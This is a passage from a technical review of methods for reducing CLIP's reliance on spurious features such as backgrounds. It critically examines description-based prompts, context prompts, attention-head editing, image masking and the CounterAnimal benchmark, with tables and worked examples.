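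The last row is evidence that CLIP responds to the meaning of the descriptions, because giving each class another class's features lowered average accuracy to 2.3 points below that of the plain prompt. On CUB, however, the swap did no harm. Bird species may have such similar descriptions that exchanging them changes little, or CLIP may be unable to match the details to the photographs. The small gain on CUB is therefore not evidence that CLIP used details such as bills or feathers.

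Random text must help by changing how the text encoder represents each class name, with averaging then cancelling some of the variation. If the encoder only added a fixed vector for "foot loud" to every class embedding, all class scores would change by the same amount and no prediction would change. *LLMs as Visual Explainers* (2023) similarly argues that averaging real descriptions reduces noise in the class-name embedding. Roth and colleagues found no notable benefit from adding random noise directly to the finished embeddings, so the variation has to pass through the text encoder.

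GPT-3's descriptions and random text gave equal average accuracy, but GPT-3's descriptions changed more of CLIP's predictions, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Adding GPT-3's descriptions to WaffleCLIP's random-text prompts that already named a broad category, such as "bird" or "food", raised average accuracy from 59.5% to 60.2%. Satellite images had the largest reported gain (48.5% to 51.6%), while accuracy on CUB stayed at 52.8%.

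Roth and colleagues also scored each class by its best-matching description instead of by the average over all its descriptions. Over eleven datasets, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.7%, slightly below plain CLIP's 55.0%. They conclude that CLIP cannot use the meaning that the descriptions add. This is weaker evidence than the swapping test, because taking a maximum favors classes with many descriptions and makes the score sensitive to a single accidental match.

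### Which descriptions CLIP prefers

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues trained a language model to write descriptions that CLIP matches closely to images of a class. The reward was the average cosine similarity between a description and the class's images, with a penalty for straying too far from the original language model. For classification, they averaged 25 of these descriptions per class. This beat the 80 templates in 33 of 42 combinations of model and dataset, and they studied those 33.

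ChatGPT sorted the descriptions by content and agreed with the researchers' judgement 86% to 88% of the time. For CLIP on CUB, 16.5% of descriptions contained no useful information about the bird. Of the rest, 36% gave only facts unrelated to its appearance, such as that the bobolink is a North American bird. On a flower dataset, those shares were 45% and 64%.

Classifying with each kind of description separately gave these accuracies:

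| Model and dataset | 80 templates | Appearance | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, birds | 51.5 | 53.4 | 50.4 |
| CLIPA, birds | 74.6 | 73.3 | 76.4 |
| CLIP, flowers | 63.3 | 66.9 | 73.5 |
| CLIP, pets | 84.7 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| CLIP, dogs | 59.6 | 55.8 | 60.6 |

With CLIP, descriptions of appearance did better than descriptions with other facts only on birds. With CLIPA, a later model of the same design, the descriptions with other facts did better on birds. The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of what the descriptions mean from the effect of averaging them, because the two sets differ in size. On flowers, the shares imply about five appearance descriptions per class and nine with other facts.

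The results show which words lie close to the images but don't explain why. A mention of North America may lie close because web captions about a species often include its range. A mention of wetlands could also match the water in the photograph. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues count both as non-visual because neither describes the bird's body, so their percentages don't measure how often descriptions mention a visible background.

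### How a description adds a shortcut

Suppose GPT-3 also lists habitats for the two birds in the example. In the forest photograph, "puffin, which lives on sea cliffs" might have a similarity of 0.18 and "toucan, which lives in tropical forests" 0.31. The averages become 1.02/4 = 0.255 for the puffin and 1.09/4 = 0.273 for the toucan, so the classifier now wrongly predicts toucan. The same two descriptions would help in a photograph of a puffin on a sea cliff. If most test images show birds in their usual surroundings, adding habitats can raise average accuracy while lowering worst-group accuracy.

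Asking only for visual features reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Menon and Vondrick asked for visual features and still got descriptions of jackfruit's taste and smell. A habitat is also visible in many photographs, so a language model may list it as a visual feature. Deleting habitats from the descriptions doesn't remove the backgrounds that CLIP associates with the class name. *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words* (2023) notes that fixing the descriptions in advance also makes it harder to discover other features, including spurious ones, that predict the class.

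Descriptions can be biased in other ways. For weddings, GPT-3 usually listed a groom in a tuxedo. Menon and Vondrick replaced the tuxedo with other clothing, such as a dashiki or a kimono, and labeled an image a wedding if any of the resulting lists scored higher than the other classes. Accuracy on weddings from various cultures rose substantially. But their challenge set consisted of wedding photographs, and giving one class several lists would raise its accuracy on such a set even if the added descriptions were irrelevant. It would be useful to check whether the method mislabels photographs of people in kimonos at other events as weddings.

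### Prompts that name the context

Prompts can also name the spurious feature. Zhang and Ré wrote one for each group, such as "a waterbird on a land background". The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Dataset and encoder | Class prompts | Group prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 36.6 / 92.2 | 55.9 / 87.8 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 25.7 / 87.3 | 27.4 / 85.5 |
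| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 74.0 / 81.9 | 70.8 / 82.6 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 62.1 / 71.9 | 72.4 / 81.8 |
| Living-17, ResNet-50 | 6.0 / 86.7 | 30.0 / 90.6 |
| Living-17, ViT-L/14 | 4.0 / 86.6 | 48.0 / 96.6 |

A simpler explanation for the large gains on Living-17 is that naming a gibbon gives CLIP more information about what an ape looks like, while naming a forest adds nothing about the appearance of a waterbird.

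Naming the background may help because both classes then have a prompt that matches it. For a bird in a forest, the closest competitors are "waterbird on land" and "landbird on land", and the mention of land should favor neither. But this alone cannot change a prediction. Suppose the embedding of a group prompt were simply a class vector v_y plus a background vector b_z. If the classifier takes the best background for each class, the score is

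max over z of û · (v_y + b_z) = û · v_y + max over z of û · b_z

The last term is the same for every class, so if differences in length are ignored, using v_y alone gives the same result. Group prompts can help only if naming a land background changes how the text encoder represents "waterbird", for example by weakening the word's usual association with water. Text encoders may differ in how well they do this, which would explain the uneven results.

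### PerceptionCLIP

An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, first have CLIP estimate the context and then classify the object given that context. Let s(y, z) be the image's similarity to the prompt for class y in context z, in CLIP's usual scaling (divided by 0.01). The two steps are

p(z | image) = Σ_y exp(s(y, z)/τ) / Σ_y,z exp(s(y, z)/τ)

p(y | image, z) = exp(s(y, z)) / Σ_y exp(s(y, z))

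The final probability of class y is the average of p(y | image, z) over the contexts z, weighted by p(z | image). The constant τ is a second temperature, and values above 1 make CLIP's estimate of the context less confident.

In an invented example, an image of a waterbird in a forest scores 27 for "waterbird on land", 26 for "landbird on land", 24 for "waterbird on water" and 22 for "landbird on water". With τ = 1, the land context has a probability of 96%. The waterbird class has a probability of 73% given land and 88% given water, so its final probability is 0.96 × 0.73 + 0.04 × 0.88 = 74%. With τ = 3, the probability of land falls to about 76% and the final probability of waterbird rises to 77%.

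With τ = 1, the two steps reduce to summing exp(s(y, z)) over the contexts for each class. An and colleagues point out that this resembles averaging over many prompts, so the method needs to be compared with prompts that contain nonsense. They made this comparison on ImageNet images that they had altered in 13 ways, such as turning them upside down or blurring them. Correct descriptions of the alteration raised average accuracy by 1.16 points, compared with 0.57 for wrong descriptions and 0.64 for random characters, so about half of the gain came from adding any text at all.

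The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. "Detailed" backgrounds include values such as "in forest" as well as land and water.

| Context in the prompts | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, none | 16.07 | 47.28 | 26.79 | 44.64 |
| Waterbirds, land or water | 16.07 | 66.07 | 16.07 | 44.94 |
| Waterbirds, detailed | 35.71 | 60.33 | 41.07 | 61.12 |
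| CelebA, none | 73.87 | 75.82 | 62.01 | 77.36 |
| CelebA, gender | 80.44 | 76.70 | 65.13 | 74.31 |
| CelebA, gender and age | 84.98 | 78.06 | 65.52 | 79.06 |
| CelebA, gender, age and race | 82.51 | 75.94 | 69.18 | 80.84 |

On Waterbirds, naming land or water in the prompt clearly helped only ViT-B/32, and it lowered ViT-B/16's score by almost 11 points. More detailed background descriptions gave better scores than the plain prompt with all four encoders, though ViT-B/32's average accuracy fell from 87.3% to 78.6%.

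PerceptionCLIP's Waterbirds scores seem to come from the training images, not the test images. ViT-B/16's scores of 26.79%, 16.07% and 41.07% correspond to 15, 9 and 23 correct images out of 56, the number of waterbirds on land in the training set. The test set has 642 such images, and no whole number of them gives 16.07%. The other scores also match training-group sizes. PerceptionCLIP doesn't train on these images, so using them gives it no unfair advantage, but the small group makes the scores imprecise.

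### SAGE

*SAGE* requires no description of the spurious feature. For each image, it tries 80 general templates, such as "a bright photo of a" followed by the class name, and measures the gap between the highest and lowest class similarity. It then classifies the image using the template with the largest gap.

The theory behind this choice is that a template affected by a spurious feature gives the classes similar scores. But in the paper's proof, a biased model gives the true class a probability near zero, which would make the gap large. With two classes, the gap is |û · (v̂₁ − v̂₂)|, regardless of which class is correct. The method could therefore choose a template that strongly favors "waterbird" because the image shows a lake. The empirical support is better. On CelebA, templates with larger gaps tended to have higher worst-group accuracy for all five models tested.

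The table compares SAGE with simpler choices on Waterbirds, again with worst-group accuracy first.

| Model | Basic prompt | Average of 80 templates | One random template | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.0 / 88.7 | 48.4 / 92.7 | 45.8 / 87.3 | 41.3 / 91.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 27.5 / 80.4 | 23.5 / 92.7 | 34.2 / 91.4 | 46.0 / 92.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 27.6 / 88.6 | 33.3 / 93.2 | 39.6 / 92.1 | 47.8 / 90.2 |
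| ALIGN | 50.0 / 72.3 | 46.1 / 81.7 | 46.6 / 80.0 | 47.0 / 81.6 |
| AltCLIP | 37.2 / 90.3 | 29.6 / 88.3 | 34.1 / 88.0 | 42.6 / 89.1 |

On Waterbirds, SAGE raises worst-group accuracy from 36.7% to 44.9%, averaged over the five models. On CelebA, it raises the average from 75.3% to 80.6% and improves every model. Part of the Waterbirds gain comes from the poor basic prompt, since a random template averages 40.1%. With the ResNet-50, a random template and the average of all 80 templates both beat SAGE.

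Averaging the 80 templates raises mean average accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.1% to 89.7% but leaves mean worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, at 36.2%. Averaging, which explains much of the benefit of language-model descriptions, may therefore do little for the worst group.

SAGE chooses a template separately for each image, but within each dataset it chooses one template for the great majority of images. This would happen if that template placed the class embeddings further apart than the others did, regardless of the image.

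### Testing whether CLIP used a feature

Pratt and colleagues looked for a link between the words in a description and the parts of an image that influence its classification. They used PartImageNet, which outlines the head, body, legs and tail of animals in ImageNet photographs. For each part, they computed a Shapley value, which is the change in the correct class's probability when that part becomes visible, averaged over different orders of revealing the parts. They subtracted each part's value under hand-written templates from its value under CuPL. The increase was larger for parts that CuPL's sentences mentioned more often.

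This is better evidence than accuracy, but it lacks a control for the meaning of the sentences. If a species has a distinctive head, GPT-3 will mention the head often, and any improved classifier may also rely on the head more. Repeating the measurement with another class's sentences, or with sentences of similar length about the tail, would show whether the wording causes CLIP to rely on the head.

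Using Grad-CAM maps, An and colleagues found that naming the correct background in the prompt moved the areas that most affected the score from the background towards the animal. Such a map shows which parts of the image affect the score, but not whether CLIP recognised the feature named in the prompt. For example, a map could highlight a puffin's whole body even if CLIP did not distinguish its orange bill from its feet.

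A direct test of whether CLIP uses the feature named in a description would change the image and the description separately. For example, a researcher could cover the bill in a photo of a puffin and measure the photo's similarity to "puffin, which has a large orange bill" and to "puffin, which has orange webbed feet" before and after. If the first similarity falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and the second from 0.26 to 0.25, then 0.04 of the first drop is specific to the bill. If both fall by 0.05, the bird has only become less recognisable as a puffin. Covering an equal area of background would control for the damage to the picture.

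Even a specific drop shows only that CLIP can detect the bill. To show that the bill affects decisions, the test would also have to replace the bill description with an irrelevant one of equal length, count how many predictions change, and compare that with the count when the bill is covered. Repeating the test with the same birds against land and water would show whether the bill still determines the prediction when the background is typical of the other class.

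## Removing spurious attention heads and image regions

RoboShot and TIE correct CLIP's final image embedding. They have to separate evidence about the bird from evidence about the background after the encoder has added the two together. Two other approaches act earlier, one by editing individual attention heads in the encoder and the other by changing the pixels around the object in the input image.

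### The embedding as a sum of heads

A Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a vector. It adds one more vector, the class token, which becomes the summary of the whole image. Each layer has an attention step, which passes information between the vectors, and a small network (an MLP), which processes each vector separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vectors instead of replacing them.

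An attention head is one of several units that work side by side in an attention step. It takes a weighted average of the patches, passes it through a learned matrix and adds the result to the class token. Because everything is added, the image embedding u, before scaling to length one, is

u = r + Σ_l Σ_h c_lh, where c_lh = Σ_i a_lhi P W_lh x_li

For head h in layer l, x_li is the vector of patch i as it enters the layer, and a_lhi is the weight the head gives that patch. W_lh is the head's matrix, and P maps the result into the space shared with text. The sum over i also includes the class token. The remainder r contains the class token's starting value and the MLPs' contributions.

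The classifier's score, u · d, is therefore also a sum. Let d be the waterbird prompt's embedding minus the landbird prompt's, and suppose the image shows a waterbird in a forest. One head responds to the bird and contributes +0.03 to the score, another responds to the background and contributes −0.05, and everything else contributes +0.01. The total is −0.01, so CLIP classifies the image as a landbird. If the background head's average contribution over all images is −0.01, replacing its output with that average raises the total to +0.03 and corrects the classification.

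Editing an attention head can change the classifier in ways that editing the prompts cannot. Two images with the same final embedding get the same scores from any set of prompts, but the heads may have contributed differently to each embedding, so editing one head can give the images different embeddings.

### TextSpan

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, first measured which parts matter. Replacing every MLP's direct contribution with its average lowered the ImageNet accuracy of an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 only from 75.3% to 74.1%, and the attention layers before the last four also had little direct effect. That left 64 heads to examine. Their algorithm, TextSpan, labels each one:

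1. Record the head's contribution to the embeddings of many images.
2. Embed a pool of 3,498 short image descriptions written mostly by ChatGPT.
3. Find the description whose match with the head's contribution varies most from image to image.
4. Remove that direction from the contributions and from the other descriptions, then repeat step 3, up to 60 times.

The top descriptions for one head in layer 22 include "Urban park greenery" and "Cozy home interior", which suggests that it encodes locations. Other heads seem to specialise in colors or in counting objects, but many have no clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions, picked the heads that encode locations, and replaced their contributions with averages. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads and kept the best result from five attempts. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The last two columns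 show results from Yeo and colleagues, who repeated the experiment.

| Encoder | Zero-shot | Random heads, best of five | TextSpan | Zero-shot, repeated | TextSpan, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 49.7 | 62.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 44.5 | 61.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 50.3 | 58.7 |

TextSpan helped in all six cases, but its gain with ViT-L/14 was 25 points in one paper and 17 in the other. A person chooses which heads to remove, and two people may interpret the same labels differently. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) reduces this manual work by having ChatGPT name each head's property after seeing five hand-labelled examples.

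The method also removes only a head's direct contribution to the embedding. Later layers still receive the head's output, so they can carry information about the background into the embedding.

### Locate-Then-Correct

Yeo and colleagues replace the reading of labels with a comparison between CLIP's right and wrong answers. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), works only with images from the mismatched groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land:

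1. Separate the images that CLIP classifies wrongly from those it classifies correctly.
2. For each image, compute every head's push towards the predicted class, which is its contribution's dot product with the predicted class's prompt minus its dot product with the other prompt. Note which head pushes hardest.
3. For each head, find the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers in which it pushes hardest.
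4. Subtract the second share from the first. A large positive difference marks a spurious head, and a large negative one marks a class head.
5. Replace the output of each spurious head with its average over the dataset.
6. Strengthen each class head by adding its component along text directions such as "webbed feet" minus "clawed feet". GPT-4o writes the descriptions.

In a mismatched image, the bird and the background suggest different classes. CLIP's wrong answers on these images usually follow the background, and its right answers usually follow the bird. Suppose a background head contributes most to 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, a bird head to 10% and 55%, and a third head to 30% of both. Subtracting the right-answer rate from the wrong-answer rate gives +45, −45 and 0 points, so the comparison identifies the first two heads and excludes the third, which is equally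 influential in both cases. Matched images would make these differences less clear because the bird and the background suggest the same class.

An experiment supports restricting the search to mismatched images. When Yeo and colleagues searched the full dataset instead, LTC mistakenly strengthened spurious heads in ViT-B/16, and worst-group accuracy fell from 73.3% to 15%. In ViT-L/14, the full search found the same heads as the restricted one, and in ViT-H/14, accuracy fell by only two points.

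The paper's formulas define a head's push towards the predicted class in one place and towards the true class in another. Only the predicted-class definition fits the paper's argument, because the head that pushes hardest towards the true class of a misclassified image counteracts the shortcut.

The next table gives worst-group and then average accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
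|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49.7 / 72.1 | 44.5 / 72.3 | 50.3 / 69.5 |
| TextSpan | 62.3 / 76.7 | 61.8 / 78.5 | 58.7 / 71.5 |
| RoboShot | 57.5 / 63.0 | 70.5 / 79.0 | 60.7 / 71.6 |
| LTC, predicted groups | 61.8 / 72.0 | 75.5 / 84.0 | 73.7 / 77.4 |
| LTC, true groups | 73.3 / 74.6 | 74.6 / 84.1 | 71.3 / 74.9 |

LTC raises worst-group accuracy by 21 to 30 points without lowering the average. Its lead over the best competing training-free method is smaller. With ViT-L/14, calibrated projection of the prompts comes within 1.3 points of LTC.

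LTC requires no training, but its main version needs images with known classes and backgrounds. The paper calls these validation images, but the sizes it lists (240 mismatched images out of 4,795) are those of the Waterbirds training set. The version with predicted groups uses CLIP to predict the backgrounds, but still seems to need class labels to distinguish correct classifications from incorrect ones. With the two larger encoders, it does slightly better than the main version, but with ViT-B/16 it does 11.5 points worse.

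### Which edit does the work

Yeo and colleagues also tested the two edits separately, and applied both to randomly chosen heads. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Spurious heads averaged | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Class heads strengthened | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |
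| Whole embedding strengthened | 45.6 | 45.2 | 42.8 |

Most of LTC's gain comes from strengthening the class heads. In ViT-L/14, LTC identifies one spurious head and two class heads. Removing the spurious head alone gains 7.3 points, less than half of what TextSpan gains by removing the location heads. Strengthening the whole embedding along the same text directions barely helps or does harm, presumably because it also amplifies the background.

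The random-head control shows that the choice of heads matters, but it puts random heads at a disadvantage because strengthening one that happens to encode the background could easily make CLIP worse. Removing random heads, by contrast, sometimes helped in the TextSpan experiment.

LTC's worst-group accuracy varies with the descriptions used for its text directions. Over three sets of descriptions, it averaged 66.7% with ViT-H/14, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so the 71.3% in the main results is at the high end. ViT-B/16 varied much less, averaging 73.6% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

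LTC can also improve a trained classifier. Yeo and colleagues trained a two-layer probe on unedited embeddings with Just Train Twice (JTT), a method that repeats difficult images during training, but used CLIP's predicted groups to choose which images to repeat. At test time, they edited the heads and fed the new embeddings to the same probe. Worst-group accuracy rose from 81.6% to 89.6% with ViT-L/14, from 72.3% to 86.4% with ViT-B/16 and from 85.7% to 89.1% with ViT-H/14. Average accuracy also rose, so the probe evidently still relied on the background to some extent, despite being trained to resist it.

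### Heads that link the background to the bird

The attention heads that push CLIP towards "waterbird" when an image contains a lake may differ from the heads that let it recognise lakes. To find the heads that recognise backgrounds, Yeo and colleagues changed the task to classifying the background and looked for the heads that contributed most to correct answers. They found different heads from those that LTC had marked as spurious.

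In one ablation on Waterbirds, averaging the output of the newly found background heads sharply reduced background classification accuracy, while averaging the output of LTC's spurious heads had much less effect. In a second ablation, CLIP had to identify the bird and background together, using prompts such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean". Removing LTC's spurious heads again reduced accuracy only slightly. The paper concludes that these heads encode the association between background and bird, since CLIP can still recognise both without them.

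A small loss could also mean that other heads carry the same information, so the ablations alone aren't conclusive. However, a separate analysis supports the same interpretation. It used Shapley values to measure how strongly each head's output matched individual caption words. Background heads responded mainly to words for the setting and class heads to words for the bird, while the association heads responded to both.

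The distinction explains how a person reading TextSpan's labels could miss the shortcut. In ViT-L/14, the background head is the layer-22 head with labels such as "Urban park greenery". The association head is in layer 23, and its top labels include "An image with dogs" and "Majestic soaring birds", neither of which mentions a location. Removing only the association head would preserve CLIP's ability to recognise scenery for other tasks. For gender, Yeo and colleagues found that the two sets of heads were the same.

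### Smaller parts than a head

A head can carry several kinds of information, so removing all of it may discard something useful. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, split each head's matrix W into separate directions with a singular value decomposition:

W = Σ_j σ_j u_j v_jᵀ

Each term reads information along one direction, u_j, and writes it along another, v_j, with strength σ_j. The method, SITH, describes each v_j as a combination of a few concepts from a dictionary. A language model then picks the directions that concern backgrounds, and SITH sets their σ_j to zero. SITH needs no images. Because it changes the weights, later layers also stop receiving the removed information.

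With an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, SITH raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.9% to 70.6% and average accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%. Removing an equal number of random directions gave 45.1% on the worst group. Gentile and colleagues got 68.0% for TextSpan in the same set-up, 2.6 points below SITH's finer edit. The original TextSpan result of 72.9% is higher than both, so it is uncertain whether smaller edits work better.

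Sparse autoencoders offer another way to divide the encoder into components. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained them on each layer of ViT-B/32 and switched off the components that were more active when the spurious feature was present. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% when they allowed other groups to lose up to four points. They also report a rise from 77.8% to 81.1% on CelebA, but they reversed the usual task by classifying gender and treating blond hair as the spurious feature.

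Work from 2026 has had more success with sparse autoencoders on Waterbirds. Yalavarthi and colleagues, for example, edit only the finished embeddings of doubtful images. *Mind the Tail* (2026) uses autoencoder components to choose which training images to keep, and reports worst-group accuracy 7.6% above the strongest competing selection method when keeping a tenth of the data. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) penalise fine-tuning for activating components that were inactive in the original CLIP. They tested this on ImageNet and its shifted versions, which measure a different kind of robustness from Waterbirds. Gentile and colleagues raise the objection to all such methods that autoencoders trained on similar data can produce entirely different components.

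### SegDebias

Instead of searching the encoder for the background, Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, find it in the picture. The method has four steps:

1. Name the region that defines the class, such as the bird or the hair.
2. Find it with an object detector that accepts text, and trace its outline with a segmentation model.
3. Cover the region and adjust the remaining pixels until CLIP finds the picture equally similar to every class prompt, to within 0.001.
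4. Put the region back and classify the whole image as usual.

The user has to know what defines the class but doesn't have to name the shortcut. Step 3 takes under 70 milliseconds per image on average. But it neutralises the surroundings only as CLIP encodes them with the bird removed. Once the bird is back, its patches and the surrounding ones interact through attention, and the surroundings may bias the prediction toward one class again.

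| Dataset and encoder | Zero-shot | SegDebias |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 45.3 / 84.4 | 71.6 / 88.2 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 25.8 / 79.8 | 36.4 / 74.8 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.5 / 69.1 | 50.2 / 61.1 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 72.8 / 87.6 | 81.6 / 85.1 |

Worst-group accuracy rises in every row, but average accuracy falls by five and eight points with the smaller encoders. With ViT-L/14, SegDebias beats calibrated projection by 2.8 points on Waterbirds and 5.5 on CelebA. PRISM, which Wu and Cai do not include in their comparison, has higher reported worst-group accuracy on both datasets.

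The paper's ablation suggests that the background explains only part of CLIP's failure on Waterbirds. With the background fully masked, average accuracy was 88.9%, but worst-group accuracy was only 56.5%. The high average implies that waterbirds are the weak class, and waterbirds from land and water scenes look alike without the background. CLIP therefore misclassifies roughly four in ten waterbirds as landbirds even when only the bird is visible. Using the adjusted background instead of a blank one raises worst-group accuracy by 15 points, perhaps because a blank background itself biases CLIP toward "landbird".

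Segmentation works only when the spurious feature lies outside the target region. On CelebA, SegDebias can neutralise the face because the task concerns hair, but the hair's length and style remain and may still indicate gender. If the task is to recognise a person's occupation, the person is the target, so neutralising everything else would leave gender cues in the image and could remove useful evidence, such as the equipment in a workshop. Wu and Cai leave abstract and entangled attributes to future work.

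*When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) proposes a check to run before masking. It compares how closely the object's patches and the background's patches match a general prompt such as "a photo of a bird". Under this check, masking is recommended on Waterbirds, where the background matches better than the bird, and advised against on CelebA, where the face matches better than its surroundings. In principle, head edits don't have this restriction, because heads can separate kinds of information that occupy the same pixels.

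## CounterAnimal and the shortcuts CLIP learned from web data

The shortcuts in Waterbirds and CelebA come from imbalances in their training images. Zero-shot CLIP is not trained on those images, so these benchmarks can reveal a shortcut in CLIP only if its web data contained the same one.

Many planted shortcuts do not meet this condition. Delzer and Bender added a watermark to CelebA photographs and made it bolder on most of the smiling faces. Their trained classifier learned to use the watermark, but a zero-shot classifier would not be expected to link a bold watermark with a smile. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, using nine kinds of object on colored backgrounds. In the training set, 80% of the images in each class had that class's own background color. Zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50 scored 69.7%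 on images with the training colors and 68.3% on images with other colors. After fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss, it scored 95.7% and 0.8%, respectively.

### Waterbirds and CelebA as tests of zero-shot CLIP

Yeo and colleagues wanted datasets on which CLIP is biased before any tuning, so they left out CelebA, where they saw no significant bias in zero-shot CLIP. Several papers, however, report a gap of 8 to 15 points between its average and worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

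Such a gap can arise with almost no difference between genders. If CLIP correctly labeled 72.8% of blond men, 74% of blond women and about 90% of everyone else, its average accuracy with CelebA's proportions would be 87.6%. Chuang and colleagues report the same worst-group accuracy (72.8%) and average accuracy (87.6%) for ViT-L/14, but in this example the gap comes from lower accuracy on blond people of both genders. Other group accuracies would also fit these two figures, so a claim of gender bias needs separate accuracies for blond men and blond women.

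Wu and Cai's masking experiment suggests that the background explains only part of zero-shot CLIP's failure on Waterbirds. The class names may also contribute, since "landbird" is rare in ordinary captions.

The benchmarks' validation sets make trained methods easier to tune than they would be in practice. Delzer and Bender also cite independent comparisons in which ordinary ERM matched or beat the specialised methods.

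### Building CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues looked for shortcuts that CLIP already had. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, consists of unedited wildlife photographs, which they collected and sorted as follows:

1. Download the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each of a set of ImageNet animals from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife.
2. Remove wrong labels, damaged files, photographs with several kinds of animal, and photographs in which the animal is hidden or fills less than half of the picture.
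3. Label each background by hand as one of 14 types, such as water, snow, grass or sky.
4. Classify every photograph with a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million web images with captions. The prompt is "A photo of" plus the class name, and the candidates are all 1,000 ImageNet classes.
5. Keep the animals for which accuracy differs by more than five points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy becomes the easy group and the one with the lowest becomes the hard group.

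This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees, and for dung beetles from 56.9% on earth to 17.0% on a person's hand.

### Model size, data size and filtering

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 45 animals with equal weight. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are web datasets filtered strictly for quality. The last three models are ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels.

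| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
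| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better-filtered data reduce the drop, while more data alone does little. Training ViT-B/16 on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, which is one-fifth the size, cut the drop by only one point. In their appendix, however, a ViT-B/16 trained on the full DataComp collection had a drop of 16.1 points, compared with 21.7 for one trained on a 140-million-pair subset, although the training runs also differed in length.

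Scaling up CLIP reduces errors on easy and hard photographs by about the same proportion. Among the models trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/32 gets 27.1% of the easy photographs and 51.3% of the hard ones wrong, while the much larger ViT-bigG/14 gets 12.4% and 23.0% wrong. The accuracy gap shrinks from 24.2 to 10.6 points, but the error rate on hard photographs remains about 1.9 times the rate on easy ones.

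The paper's most surprising claim is that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP on these photographs. The two ViT-B/32 models strongly support this, with a drop of 15.5 points for the ImageNet model and 30.2 for CLIP. But the ImageNet model is also much more accurate on the easy photographs. Its hard accuracy is practically the same as that of a CLIP model with similar easy accuracy, the ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp (64.4% and 64.2%). The ImageNet ViT-B/16, however, still leads OpenAI's ViT-L/14 by almost five points. Wang and colleagues also accounted for easy accuracy, by fitting a trend line of hard against easy accuracy to each family, and still found the ImageNet models more robust.

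MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, two chat models that connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model, dropped by 8.3 and 10.0 points. But they recognised fewer than half of the easy animals, even when choosing from only 20 names.

### A CLIP model chose the photographs

Choosing the best and worst backgrounds from a model's own results guarantees that this model will show a drop. Suppose the model were right 60% of the time whatever the background. With 130 photographs for each of four backgrounds, the best and worst would differ by about nine points on average by chance, well over the five-point threshold.

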